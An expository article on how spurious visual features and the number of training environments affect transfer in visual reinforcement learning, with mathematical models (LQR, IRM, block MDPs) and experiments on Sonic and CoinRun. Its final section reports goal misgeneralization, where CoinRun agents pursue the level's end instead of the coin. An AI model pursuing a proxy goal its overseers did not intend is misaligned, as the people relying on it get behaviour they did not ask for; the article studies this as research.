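# Spurious features and the number of training environments in visual reinforcement learning

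## How visual agents are trained and how transfer is measured

Visual reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns from images how to act by trial and error. The agent receives an image, chooses an action and gets a numerical score for the result. Over many thousands of attempts, training shifts it toward actions that score well. Engineers have applied the method to video games, robot arms and navigation. Because an image contains far more information than the task needs, an agent can come to depend on a background, a colour or some other detail that merely accompanied success during training, and then fail where that detail is missing or different. A common remedy is to train in several visual settings rather than one. Researchers do not all use the terms "setting", "distraction" and "environment" in the same way, so judging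 whether the remedy works requires clear definitions.

### A walker in front of a video

In one task, a simulated two-legged figure has to walk forward while a video plays behind it. The figure comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physical control tasks, and later researchers added the video. At each time step, the simulator draws an image of the scene, which is the agent's *observation*. The agent responds with an *action*, here a set of forces on the joints. The simulator moves the body accordingly and returns a *reward*, which is high when the figure is upright and moving at the right speed. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes this loop for the whole suite. An *episode* begins when the simulator resets and normally lasts 1,000 steps. Each reward is between 0 and 1, so the *return*, or total reward for an episode, is between 0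 and 1,000.

The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts it to raise the expected return, usually with the help of a *critic*, or value function, which estimates how much more reward the agent will collect under its current policy. Single rewards are a poor guide to whether an action was good. A walker that has begun to topple may still earn a decent reward at that step, and only the drop in the critic's estimate shows that its last action was a mistake.

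An *encoder*, the first part of the network, turns each image into a short list of numbers, the *representation*, and the policy and critic work from that list. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019), each image is 84 by 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers, while five numbers completely describe the suite's cart-and-pole task. In *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021), Stone, Ramirez and colleagues used an encoder with four layers of image filters and an output of 50 numbers. The policy and critic shared the encoder, but only the critic's errors changed it during training. An image feature that helps to predict return can therefore enter the representation, whether or not it belongs to the task.

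### The model o = g(s, x)

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, write the observation as

o = g(s, x)

where s is the *latent state*, the facts that determine reward and what happens next, and x stands for the visual factors that have no bearing on the task. For the walker, s holds the positions and speeds of its joints and x is the current frame of the video. The function g is the drawing of the picture. An *environment* is then one version of the task with its own x: same body, same physics, same reward, different video. A visual factor of this kind is a *distraction*, and a distraction is *dynamic* if it changes during an episode, as a playing video does and a still photograph does not.

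The same authors split what happens from one step to the next into two factors:

pᵉ(o′, r | o, a) = p(s′, r | s, a) · qᵉ(x′ | x)

The left side is the probability of the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the present observation o and the action a, in environment e. The first factor on the right does not depend on e, because the walker's body obeys the same physics whichever video plays behind it. Only the second factor, which describes how one video frame follows another, differs between environments. An agent that learns to predict whole images therefore learns about its training videos as well as about walking.

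The model depends on two assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume first that each observation determines both s and x, so no part of the body's state is hidden. A single frame violates this assumption because it does not show speed, which is why Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, gave their agents three consecutive frames at a time on the control tasks. If the assumption holds, a policy can infer s, ignore x, and earn the same return in front of any video. Such a policy transfers perfectly, but training on a given set of videos may not find it. The second assumption, which many real images violate, is that x is independent of the state and of the agent's actions, so the video plays the same way whatever the walker does.

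### Irrelevant features and spurious features

Kim, Ha and Kim (2025), in *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*, list shadows, clouds and light among the image elements that do not matter to the task. If a cloud drifts at random behind the walker, its position does not help predict current or future reward, so the cloud is irrelevant but not spurious.

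In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the player runs to the right, reward grows with horizontal progress, and the scenery slides backward as the character moves. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) examined an agent from this game using saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the scoreboard, clouds and background textures. The position of the scenery is a good indicator of the player's progress, but it has no bearing on which button to press, and in a level with different scenery the indicator is wrong or absent. A *spurious feature* is an image feature like this, which correlates with reward or with good actions in training but not in other environments. Song and colleagues named the resulting failure *observational overfitting*, in which the agent overfits to properties of the observation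 that are irrelevant to the task's underlying dynamics.

Song and colleagues write the observation as h(f(s), g_θ(s)), where f(s) is the part of the picture that looks the same in every environment, such as the player and the monsters, and g_θ(s) is the part whose look depends on the environment θ. The function h combines the two parts, as g does in o = g(s, x). Both parts depend on the state, so the distraction x moves with s in the scrolling cloud, unlike in the independent video. An agent can therefore judge progress from the background almost as well as from the player. They stressed this difference from earlier tests with changing backgrounds, in which the background was only loosely connected with progress or not at all.

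Even an independent video can correlate with reward over a finite training run, because it has a limited number of frames in a fixed order and some of them will coincide with good stretches of walking by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that agents with a single training environment may easily encode spurious information. Whether a feature is spurious thus depends as much on the training data as on the feature itself. The concept is slightly different in robotics, because many robots learn by copying recorded demonstrations and have no reward for a feature to correlate with. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), which covers robot policies that take camera images and a verbal instruction, describes camera viewpoint, background and lighting that correlate with successful actions in the training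 data.

A new background can also hurt the performance of an agent that never relied on the old one. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on clean images and tests them on images with visual distractions. It attributes the drop in performance first to the encoder, which turns unfamiliar images into values outside the range it produced in training. In agents that plan with a learned model of the world, the error then grows with each imagined step. On this account, performance can drop without any spurious feature, so a low score on a new video background is, by itself, weak evidence that the agent relied on a false cue. Establishing that requires altering the suspected cue and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

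### Two meanings of "multiple distractions"

Wang and colleagues describe observations with multiple distractions, meaning *mixed distractions*, where the agent trains in three environments, each with its own video, and any one image contains only one video. Stone and colleagues use nearly the same words for *combined distractions*, where a single image shows the effects of a moved camera, changed object colours and a background video together.

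With mixed distractions, the walker appears in front of a beach in one episode and a street in the next, and comparing episodes could in principle show the agent that the background is irrelevant. Combined distractions make each image harder to interpret but don't provide this comparison by themselves, and an agent can meet changes of background, colour and camera pose in every episode of a single environment. A training run can also contain both kinds of distraction. Stone and colleagues defined two benchmarks, the easier of which has small changes of colour and camera pose in every image and four background videos. The harder one has larger changes and eight videos.

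Stone and colleagues treat the number of background videos as a level of difficulty, since more videos give the agent more to cope with. Wang and colleagues treat it as the number of training environments, so more videos should help. Both descriptions can be right, because more videos can make the task harder to learn while improving transfer.

### Zero-shot transfer and the generalization gap

*Zero-shot transfer* is performance in unseen environments without further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) formalise it in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each environment has a *context*, such as the seed from which a game generates a level or the settings that determine a distraction, and the context stays the same throughout an episode. The agent trains on one set of contexts, then researchers freeze the policy and measure its expected return on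 another set. Much of the earlier work on reinforcement learning scored the policy in the same environment in which it had trained.

The *generalization gap* is the average return in the training environments minus the average return in unseen ones:

gap(π) = R_train(π) − R_unseen(π)

Here π is the policy. A walker that averages 900 in front of its training videos and 450 in front of new ones has a gap of 450.

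A smaller gap between training and test return does not always mean better transfer, because the gap also shrinks when training return falls. Suppose a walker scores 900 on its training videos and 450 on new ones. If a change to the training method lowers the first score to 600 and leaves the second at 450, the gap shrinks from 450 to 150, but the agent is no better on either set. If the change gives 900 and 750 instead, the gap is also 150, but the agent has improved on new videos. An agent that acts at random scores about equally badly everywhere and has a gap near zero. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of the gaps in their games are small only because agents do poorly in both training and test. When Stone and colleagues added more background videos, return on the training videos fell while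 return on unseen videos rose and then levelled off. Part of the narrowing therefore came from lower training return, which the gap alone does not show.

Kirk and colleagues recommend return in unseen environments as the main measure, with the generalization gap as a supplement. They see a use for the gap because benchmark tasks seldom resemble the place where an agent will eventually work, and someone who needs the deployed agent to behave much as it did in training may prefer a small gap to a slightly higher test score. That priority seems right for studying how many environments to train on, and studies should also report the training return so that readers can see whether a change in the gap came from training or test return.

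### The two main test beds

The first is the DeepMind Control Suite with distractions added. The original suite, introduced in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), shows a body against a plain, constant background, so researchers add videos, colour changes or camera movement without changing the physics. The suite is still in use. Park and colleagues test on six of its tasks, and *V-Simba* (2026) treats it as a standard benchmark but leaves out the easy tasks, which are no longer very challenging.

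Procgen, a benchmark by Cobbe and colleagues, consists of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates from random seeds. Researchers train an agent on a fixed number of levels of one game (500 in the standard hard setting, 200 in the easy one) and test it on the full range of levels the program can produce.

One environment means something different in nearly every study.

| Study | One environment | Used in training | Used for testing |
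|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wang | the task with one fixed appearance | 1 | random colours; natural videos |
| Stone and colleagues, backgrounds | one background video | up to 60 | 30 other videos |
| Wang and colleagues, backgrounds | one background video | 1, 2 or 3 | 30 other videos |
| Wang and colleagues, colours | one strength of colour change | 1, 2 or 3, with strengths from 0.1 to 0.2 | strength 0.5 |
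| Cobbe and colleagues | one game level | 100 to 100,000 | the full range of levels |

Wang and colleagues define "environment" broadly in their colour experiment. Each environment is a limit, on a scale from 0 to 1, on how far colours may differ from the original, so the walker's colours vary within a single environment. The test environment is well outside the training range.

Cobbe and colleagues use the word "environment" for a whole Procgen game, so their benchmark has 16 environments, whereas here each level is an environment. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) also models each level as a separate decision process. The generator changes the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear, so a new level brings new latent states as well as a new x. An agent that fails on a new level may have relied on a spurious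 background, or it may never have learned to get past obstacles shaped like the ones there, and the return does not distinguish between these causes.

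## Mathematical models of why one environment is not enough

Mathematical models isolate the effect of spurious features by keeping the latent state, physics and reward the same across environments and changing only the image. In the scheme of Song and colleagues, the shared features f(s) and the environment-dependent features g_θ(s) both encode the state, so an agent trained under a single θ can act well using either. The number of environments it needs to tell them apart depends on the assumptions about the features and how the agent learns.

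### One quantity seen twice

Suppose the latent state is a single number s, the distance of a cart from the middle of its track, with mean zero and variance one. The agent sees two numbers, (s, ws). The first is f(s), the cart itself, and the second is g_w(s), the shift of the scenery behind it. The factor w is fixed within an environment and differs between environments. The right action is always ks, for some constant k. The agent multiplies what it sees by two weights, u and v, so its action is us + v(ws), and its average squared error is

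L(u, v) = E[(us + vws − ks)²] = (u + vw − k)²

With w = 1 as the only training environment, the error is zero whenever u + v = k. The weights (k, 0) satisfy this, and so do (0, k), which rely entirely on the scenery. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to lower the error. Here the two input numbers are identical, so each step changes both weights equally, and weights that start at zero end at (k/2, k/2). Training error is then zero, but in an environment with w = −1 the action is (k/2)s − (k/2)s = 0, so the agent does nothing wherever the cart is.

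If training covers both w = 1 and w = −1, the average error becomes

½(u + v − k)² + ½(u − v − k)² = (u − k)² + v²

which is zero only at (k, 0). The second environment forces the weight on the scenery to zero.

Training on w = 1 and w = 0.9 also determines the weights, because u + v = k and u + 0.9v = k have only one common solution, again (k, 0). However, gradient descent takes far longer to find it. The error surface is now a valley, with about 1,450 times more curvature across it than along it. The weights quickly reach the valley floor near (0.52k, 0.50k), then move toward (k, 0) about 1,450 times more slowly. If the initial fit takes 100 updates, the correction takes about 145,000. When the weights reach the floor, the training error has already fallen to 0.06% of its starting value, so training appears to have converged, although the agent's action at w = −1 is still under 3% of the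 correct one.

The curvature along the floor is roughly proportional to the variance of w across the training environments. Adding 98 environments evenly spaced between 0.9 and 1 would lower that variance and make the correction about three times slower than with the two end values alone. Two environments are enough here if they differ a lot. These figures are for plain gradient descent without noise, and a more elaborate optimiser would give different ones.

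### The linear quadratic regulator

Song and colleagues made the same argument for a standard problem in control theory, the *linear quadratic regulator*. Its state is a list of numbers that evolves by a linear rule, and each step has a cost:

s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t,  cost = s_tᵀQ s_t + a_tᵀR a_t

The cost (negative reward) penalises large actions and states far from zero. The best policy is linear, a = P★s for some matrix P★. The regulator is convenient for studying transfer because training can use the exact gradient of the cost, without random sampling. Every local minimum of the cost is also global, so poor transfer can't be explained by training getting stuck in a worse minimum.

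The agent doesn't see s. It sees W_c s stacked on top of W_θ s, where W_c is the same matrix everywhere and each environment has its own random W_θ. The columns of both matrices are perpendicular and of unit length, so W_cᵀW_c = I and W_θᵀW_θ = I, and either half of the observation is enough to recover the whole state. Now take any number α and the policy

K_α = [ α P★W_cᵀ , (1 − α) P★W_θᵀ ]

Applied to the observation o, it gives

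K_α o = α P★W_cᵀW_c s + (1 − α) P★W_θᵀW_θ s = P★s

so every α is optimal in environment θ. In a different environment θ′, the last term becomes (1 − α) P★W_θᵀW_θ′ s. For two random matrices with many rows, W_θᵀW_θ′ is close to zero, and the agent delivers roughly α times the right action plus some error. Only α = 1 works everywhere. The weights (k/2, k/2) of the cart example correspond to α = ½.

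By default, Song and colleagues used 100 shared numbers and 1,000 environment-dependent ones. When they varied the second count, d_noise, the generalization gap grew roughly as √d_noise, so quadrupling the number of background features roughly doubled the gap. They measured this relationship but did not prove it. They also found that extra linear layers shrank the gap, although such layers don't change which policies the network can express. The gap therefore depends on which solution in the family training reaches, as well as on the family's existence.

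They did prove a result for a regulator that runs for one step. The state has n numbers, the environment-dependent part of the observation has p, the next state is s + a, and the cost is half its squared length, so the right action is −s. Writing W for W_c stacked on W_θ, the gradient of the cost is

∇C(K) = (I + KW) Wᵀ

Each row of this gradient is a linear combination of the n rows of Wᵀ, but each row of the policy K has n + p entries. Gradient descent can therefore change K only in the n directions that the environment's observations span. The components of the initial weights in the other p directions never change, and they produce wrong actions in a new environment.

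Even a policy that starts at zero keeps a spurious part. With m training environments, gradient descent gives the shared features m/(m + 1) of the weight they should have, which is one half for a single environment, two thirds for two and ten elevenths for ten. The theorem's expression for the expected cost in a new environment simplifies to

n(1 + mn/p) / (2(m + 1)²)

For n = 10 and p = 1,000, a policy that does nothing has a cost of 5. Training from zero weights lowers the cost to 1.26 with one environment, 0.57 with two and 0.05 with ten. If the starting weights are random, the part of them that remains after training adds to the cost, and this term falls far more slowly as environments are added. With starting weights of variance one, it is about 75 with one environment and 50 with ten, and it falls to about 1 only with 100 environments, which together span all 1,000 environment-dependent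 directions. The term is proportional to the variance of the starting weights, so the number of environments needed depends partly on the network's initialization.

The theorem is optimistic in assuming that each new environment shows n directions that no earlier one has shown, since real backgrounds overlap. It also does not explain the √d_noise growth, because the one-step cost does not rise with p in that way. Song and colleagues suspect that the more complicated cost surface of the long-running regulator leads gradient descent to worse solutions.

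The regulator differs from real images in two ways. The shared and changing parts of its observation occupy fixed positions, so penalizing the weights on the changing part would solve the problem, but in a picture the walker moves across the background and covers some of it. The changing part of the regulator's observation also reveals the entire state. The scenery in *Sonic* reveals how far the player has run but nothing about the monsters, so an agent could not play as well from the scenery as from the player and the monsters. The regulator shows how strongly an agent can come to rely on a spurious feature, and agents probably rely less on most backgrounds.

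### What a bound in 1/√m can and cannot predict

Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee that does not need linear policies. Song and colleagues took it from a 2019 theory paper whose first author is a different Wang from the one behind the model o = g(s, x). Suppose the m training environments are a random sample from the same distribution as the test environments. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

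gap ≤ Rad_m(R_Π) + O(√(log(1/δ)/m))

Here Π is the set of policies that training could return, and Rad_m is its *Rademacher complexity*. Suppose we flip a coin for each environment and choose the policy in Π whose return in the heads environments most exceeds its return in the tails ones. The complexity is the average of this difference. It is large if Π contains policies that recognise an environment by its background and behave differently in each. It is zero if every policy in Π ignores g_θ and they all earn the same return, because heads and tails then cancel on average.

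The second term shrinks as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many environments. For returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, 95% confidence, and an unknown constant set to one, the term is 1.0 for three environments, 0.08 for 500 and 0.005 for 100,000. With three background videos, the bound is therefore too loose to limit the gap. With hundreds of game levels, it could be informative, but only if the complexity term is also small. Computing that term for a deep network would mean searching over every policy the network can express.

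The inequality gives only an upper bound on the gap, so it does not predict the gap's size or how the gap changes as environments are added. It also does not depend on which policy gradient descent picks out of Π, which was the central question in the regulator example. And it covers only new environments from the training distribution. If w always falls between 0.9 and 1 in training, a hundred such environments give a guarantee for other values in that range but not for w = −1. Song and colleagues also tried related bounds from supervised learning, which use the size of the network's weights. As they added layers to the regulator's policy, these bounds grew while the actual gap shrank.

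### Causal prediction in block MDPs

Causal methods try to find the features that would work in every environment, including ones unlike any in training. They assume that if a feature causes the outcome, its relation to the outcome should be the same everywhere, while a spurious relation will vary between environments.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to reinforcement learning. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the usual formal description of a task. It consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A *block MDP* resembles the model o = g(s, x). Environments differ only in how a state turns into an observation, and no observation can come from two different states. A relaxed version lets the irrelevant part of the observation depend on the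 state and follow its own dynamics in each environment, so it covers both *Sonic*'s scrolling scenery and a video that is independent of the state.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure starts from the reward and searches for the minimal set of observed variables that predicts it the same way in all training environments. It then treats each of those variables as a new target and repeats the search until it finds no new variables. The result is the set of the reward's causal ancestors. Direct causes alone are not enough, because the agent has to predict return over many steps. In the cart-and-pole task, the reward depends on position and angle, but the return also depends on both velocities. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, keeping exactly the ancestors preserves the reward and the dynamics in every environment of the family.

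They also showed that the method fails when the training environments vary too little. In one of their examples, a robot washes dishes in kitchens where the wallpaper is irrelevant to the task. If every training kitchen has the same wallpaper, a description of the state that includes it predicts rewards and next states just as reliably as one that leaves it out. More training in those kitchens doesn't reveal the difference, and the robot fails in the first kitchen with different wallpaper. Adding a second training kitchen would reveal the problem, but only if its wallpaper were different.

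The guarantee depends on five assumptions, and images satisfy few of them.

| Assumption | Background videos behind the walker | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Each observation determines the latent state | Roughly true with several frames; one frame hides speed | False when objects hide one another or leave the view |
| Given the present observation, the parts of the next one vary independently | False for pixels: one random push on a leg changes many together | False for pixels |
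| Each environment alters a single variable | True if the whole background counts as one variable; false for pixels | False when a new room changes light, layout and furniture together |
| The alteration leaves the causes of reward alone | True, since the physics is the same | False for Procgen levels, which also change the layout |
| Reward and next state are linear in the variables | False for pixels | False for pixels |

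Most of these failures occur because a pixel is not a causal variable. The walker's knee has a position, but it appears in different pixels from one frame to the next. Computation is another obstacle, because the search grows exponentially with the number of variables and one image from the control tasks has more than 21,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a second version for images, in which a neural network learns the variables and a penalty discourages it from encoding which environment an image came from. The identifiability proof does not cover this version.

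They do give an error bound for learned representations, and argue that it improves with the total number of samples rather than the number of environments. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the bound contains the worst prediction error over all possible observations, including those from environments outside training. A million frames with one background video are poor evidence about errors with another.

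### How many environments invariance needs

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) turned the causal idea into a training objective for neural networks, known as IRM. It asks for a representation on which one and the same predictor is the best possible in every training environment:

minimise the average error of β on Φ, subject to β being optimal on Φ in each environment

Here Φ is the representation and β is the predictor that uses it. In the cart example, a representation that mixes the two numbers equals (u + vw)s, and its best multiplier is k/(u + vw). This multiplier is the same at w = 1 and w = 0.9 only if v = 0. Exact invariance therefore rules out the scenery even if the two environments differ only slightly. With only one environment, every representation satisfies the condition.

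The number of environments required rises with the number of spurious features, and real images have many. A theorem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* requires a number of environments proportional to the number of parameters in the representation. The paper calls this pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in its experiments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derived a more precise count. In their model, each example has a label y of +1 or −1, a set of invariant features whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, and d_e environmental features whose average given the label changes with the environment. The learner sees some function f of both sets of features, knows which environment each example came from, and has unlimited examples from each environment.

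If f is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when the number of training environments, E, is greater than d_e. When E ≤ d_e, its best solution uses environmental features. The proof constructs this solution by finding a weighted sum of the environmental features that relates to the label in the same way in every training environment. Each environment imposes one equation on the d_e weights, and up to d_e such equations can usually be solved together. The resulting sum passes the invariance test and lowers the training error, so IRM selects it, but it fails in a new environment. The cart example has one spurious feature, so two environments are just enough.

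This requirement is hard to meet for images. A background video could easily have hundreds of independent features, and three videos would then be far below the threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues read the earlier theorem as requiring even more, about d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of values in the observation and r the number in the representation. For one 84-by-84 colour image and a representation of 50 numbers, that is about 21,500 environments.

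Drawing a scene is not a linear operation, however, so neither count applies directly to images. For non-linear f, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training environments and all features elsewhere. They proved that it differs from the ideal predictor on a fraction of the training data that shrinks exponentially with d_e. At one setting of their formula with 100 environmental features, that fraction is about four examples in a million. The predictor incurs almost no IRM penalty. Yet in an environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves like a predictor trained without IRM, and it is wrong on nearly every example if the spurious correlation reverses strongly enough. Preventing this requires training environments that roughly cover the space of possible environments, in which case ordinary training would also do well.

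This proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not whether gradient descent ever reaches one. Only some of the other assumptions hold in visual reinforcement learning. In a simulator, the environment each image came from is known, but data from each environment are finite, there are no labels, and the agent's own behaviour determines which images it collects. Any correlation between an independent video and good actions is due to chance and does not last, so the model probably overstates the danger in that case.

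Adding environments does not always fix a failure of IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a toy problem with two input bits, in which two environments are provably enough to identify the invariant predictors. A simplified form of IRM still fails on this problem because its test of invariance accepts predictors that are not invariant.

### Diversity against sample size

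*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much environments differ instead of counting them. It studies supervised learning, in which a model predicts labels from fixed data, rather than reinforcement learning. Of the d features in its model, k are invariant and the rest are spurious. The *separation*, γ, is how far the average value of a spurious feature shifts between environments. If the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant ones, as in the wallpaper problem.

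Their general condition for identifying the invariant features needs at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious features, and so agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer environments can do if the spurious features vary in a simple way. When the environments differ enough in every spurious direction, the number of samples needed from each is proportional to

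k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments. Doubling the separation cuts the requirement to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments at the same separation cuts it to half per environment, which leaves the total unchanged. The cart example has the same square in it, since the speed of the correction there depended on the squared difference between the values of w.

In synthetic tests, Zhou and colleagues measured what fraction of the invariant features a method selected. Increasing the diversity parameter γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised this fraction from 0.20 to 1.00, and increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised it from 0.70 to 1.00. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the sample-size test started much higher and both reached the maximum. More notably, at γ = 0.1 the method did no better than random selection, which would also score 0.20 because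 4 of the 20 features in the default setting are invariant. That setting has only four environments, while the general condition requires 17, so full recovery there supports their view that the condition is stricter than necessary.

They found a similar pattern in images of handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label. Accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy rose from 54% at the lowest diversity setting to 76% at the highest with ordinary training, and from 61% to 84% with IRM. Starting from ordinary training at low diversity, increasing diversity therefore added 22 points, while switching to IRM added 7.

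Their main theorem shows that enough data for an exhaustive search to find the invariant feature may not be enough for any fast algorithm. They construct problems where this happens, using as few as two environments, on the assumption that a certain search problem is hard. In their synthetic tests, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Visual agents are trained with fast, approximate methods, so they may fail to learn the invariant feature even when the data are sufficient to identify it.

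### Uncertainty about the test environment

In all the models so far, transfer depends on finding the right features. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that finding them is only part of the problem. An agent trained in few environments cannot be sure how the next one works, and a good policy should account for that uncertainty.

One thought experiment involves a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training for the highest return teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would have been the better strategy, even though it was worse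 in every training zoo. With enough training zoos, the robot eventually reads new maps well enough for map reading to be the better strategy.

The training data D are consistent with many possible MDPs, and a belief assigns each one a probability. Suppose we draw one of these MDPs at random at the start of each episode and place the agent in it without revealing which. The agent then faces a *partially observed* MDP, or POMDP, because it can't directly observe which MDP it is in. Ghosh and colleagues named this the *epistemic POMDP*, since the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, even if the image itself conceals nothing. They proved that a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in the epistemic POMDP, provided that the beliefs held before training were correct.

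The best policy in a POMDP generally uses memory, because what happens early in an episode helps reveal which environment the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues illustrated this with a game in which an agent guesses the type of clothing in a picture and loses a point for each wrong guess until it guesses correctly. A standard agent learned to give one fixed answer per picture, which is optimal on the training pictures. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess for the rest of the episode. An agent that ruled out wrong answers did equally well in training and much better on new pictures.

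Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.8 to one label and 0.2 to the other. If it guesses the likelier label first and switches when that is wrong, it loses 0.2 points on average. Without memory, the best it can do is guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, here two to one, which loses 0.8 points on average. If it always guesses the likelier label, it loses nothing in four cases out of five but keeps losing points without limit in the fifth.

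In the cart example, an agent trained only at w = 1 has no evidence on whether to follow the cart or the scenery, which is the spurious feature. At w = −1, the action is ks if it follows the cart and −ks if it follows the scenery. If the agent considers the two rules equally likely and has one attempt, the action with the lowest expected squared error is zero, which the weights (k/2, k/2) also produce. With several attempts, it could try ks, look at the reward and switch to −ks if necessary. Training at w = −1 as well removes the uncertainty, so the agent does not need to experiment.

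To apply this idea, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels and penalised them for disagreeing. They then combined the four into one policy that can still take any action at least one of them favours. With 200 training levels per game in four Procgen games, the combined policy beat PPO, a widely used training algorithm, on unseen levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the game Maze, PPO's return on unseen levels fell during training to below that of the untrained, random policy, while the combined policy avoided this decline.

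The random selections are a crude approximation of the agent's real uncertainty because they contain only training levels. If all the training levels share a background, every selection does too, and the four policies are unlikely to differ in how they respond to it. With a single training environment, all four selections are identical.

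## Experiments that add, remove or move one visual cue

Researchers can use a mathematical model to show that an agent might rely on a spurious cue, but to find out whether a trained agent does, they have to change the cue and leave the rest of the task alone. In such experiments, they have hidden a cue, shown the agent only that cue, moved the reward away from its usual place, and redrawn the same game with different colours and lighting.

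### The scoreboard in *Sonic*

In 2019, Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* until they reached a reward of 5,000, then tested them on 11 other levels. Each level was one environment. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard in the top-left corner, which includes a timer. The game is deterministic (the same button presses always have the same result), so the timer correlates with the player's progress through a level.

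A saliency map can't show whether the agent would do better on new levels without the parts the map highlights, because the agent has only trained with the scoreboard in view. Song and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, the agent saw only the scoreboard, and it reached 5,000 in training. So the scoreboard alone is enough to do well on the training levels, although an agent that sees the whole picture doesn't necessarily use it.

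In the other experiment, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a simple image network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a deeper one. These gains were two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40. The levels, physics and reward were the same with and without the rectangle. The agents transferred better with less information, which is direct evidence that seeing the scoreboard had made them transfer worse.

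However, the gains were only 8% and 11%, and reward on unseen levels stayed far below the 5,000 reached in training. Training and test rewards are not strictly comparable, because the tests began from several starting positions within each level. Unseen levels also have new obstacles, which no mask can help with. The rectangle also left the clouds and background textures visible, and the saliency maps had highlighted those too. An agent that loses one false cue can switch to another, so masking a single cue may understate how much the agent relies on false cues in general.

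### Showing only the misleading features

Song and colleagues also did the reverse, removing everything except the misleading features. They passed the state of a simple control task, a short list of numbers, through two networks with random weights to produce two images. The first network, f, was the same in every environment, while the second, g_θ, had new random weights in each. The agent normally saw half of each image, side by side, but in the memorization test it saw only the g_θ image.

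No single rule can decode the g_θ images of all environments at once, so the agent can succeed only by learning each training environment's code separately. Its training score then measures how much it can memorize. With a linear quadratic regulator as the underlying task, the three networks had very different limits:

| Network | Parameters | Environments memorized |
|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30, but not 50 |
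| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2, but not 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | fewer than 2 |

The largest of the three networks memorized the least and transferred best when the agent could see both halves of the image. The networks ranked in the same order on the video game CoinRun. Poor training probably doesn't explain why the largest network memorized so little, since all three reached the maximum training reward on similar tasks when the shared half was visible.

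Song and colleagues attribute the result to *residual blocks*, groups of layers whose output the network adds to their input. IMPALA-LARGE has more of these than IMPALA. In their view, the blocks act as an implicit regularizer, steering gradient descent toward simpler solutions without an explicit penalty, much as extra linear layers did in the regulator model. Residual layers also improved transfer in their tests with small, non-convolutional networks, which supports the idea. But the three image networks also differ in depth and layout, so the memorization test doesn't isolate the effect of the blocks. An earlier study of mazes found that networks with more parameters memorized more, but the number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to memorization when the architecture also changes.

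### A coin that always lies at the end

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid monsters and pits to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

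Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*: the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This failure differs from those in *Sonic* because the coin's position determines the reward and so is part of the latent state s. Moving the coin changes s, whereas a new background changes only x. The ambiguity is the same, though. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn identical rewards in every training level, so the reward does not favor either goal.

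An agent that runs to the right will hit many moved coins by accident, so how often it collects them is a poor measure of what it learned. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed the moved coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have had some effect on their behavior.

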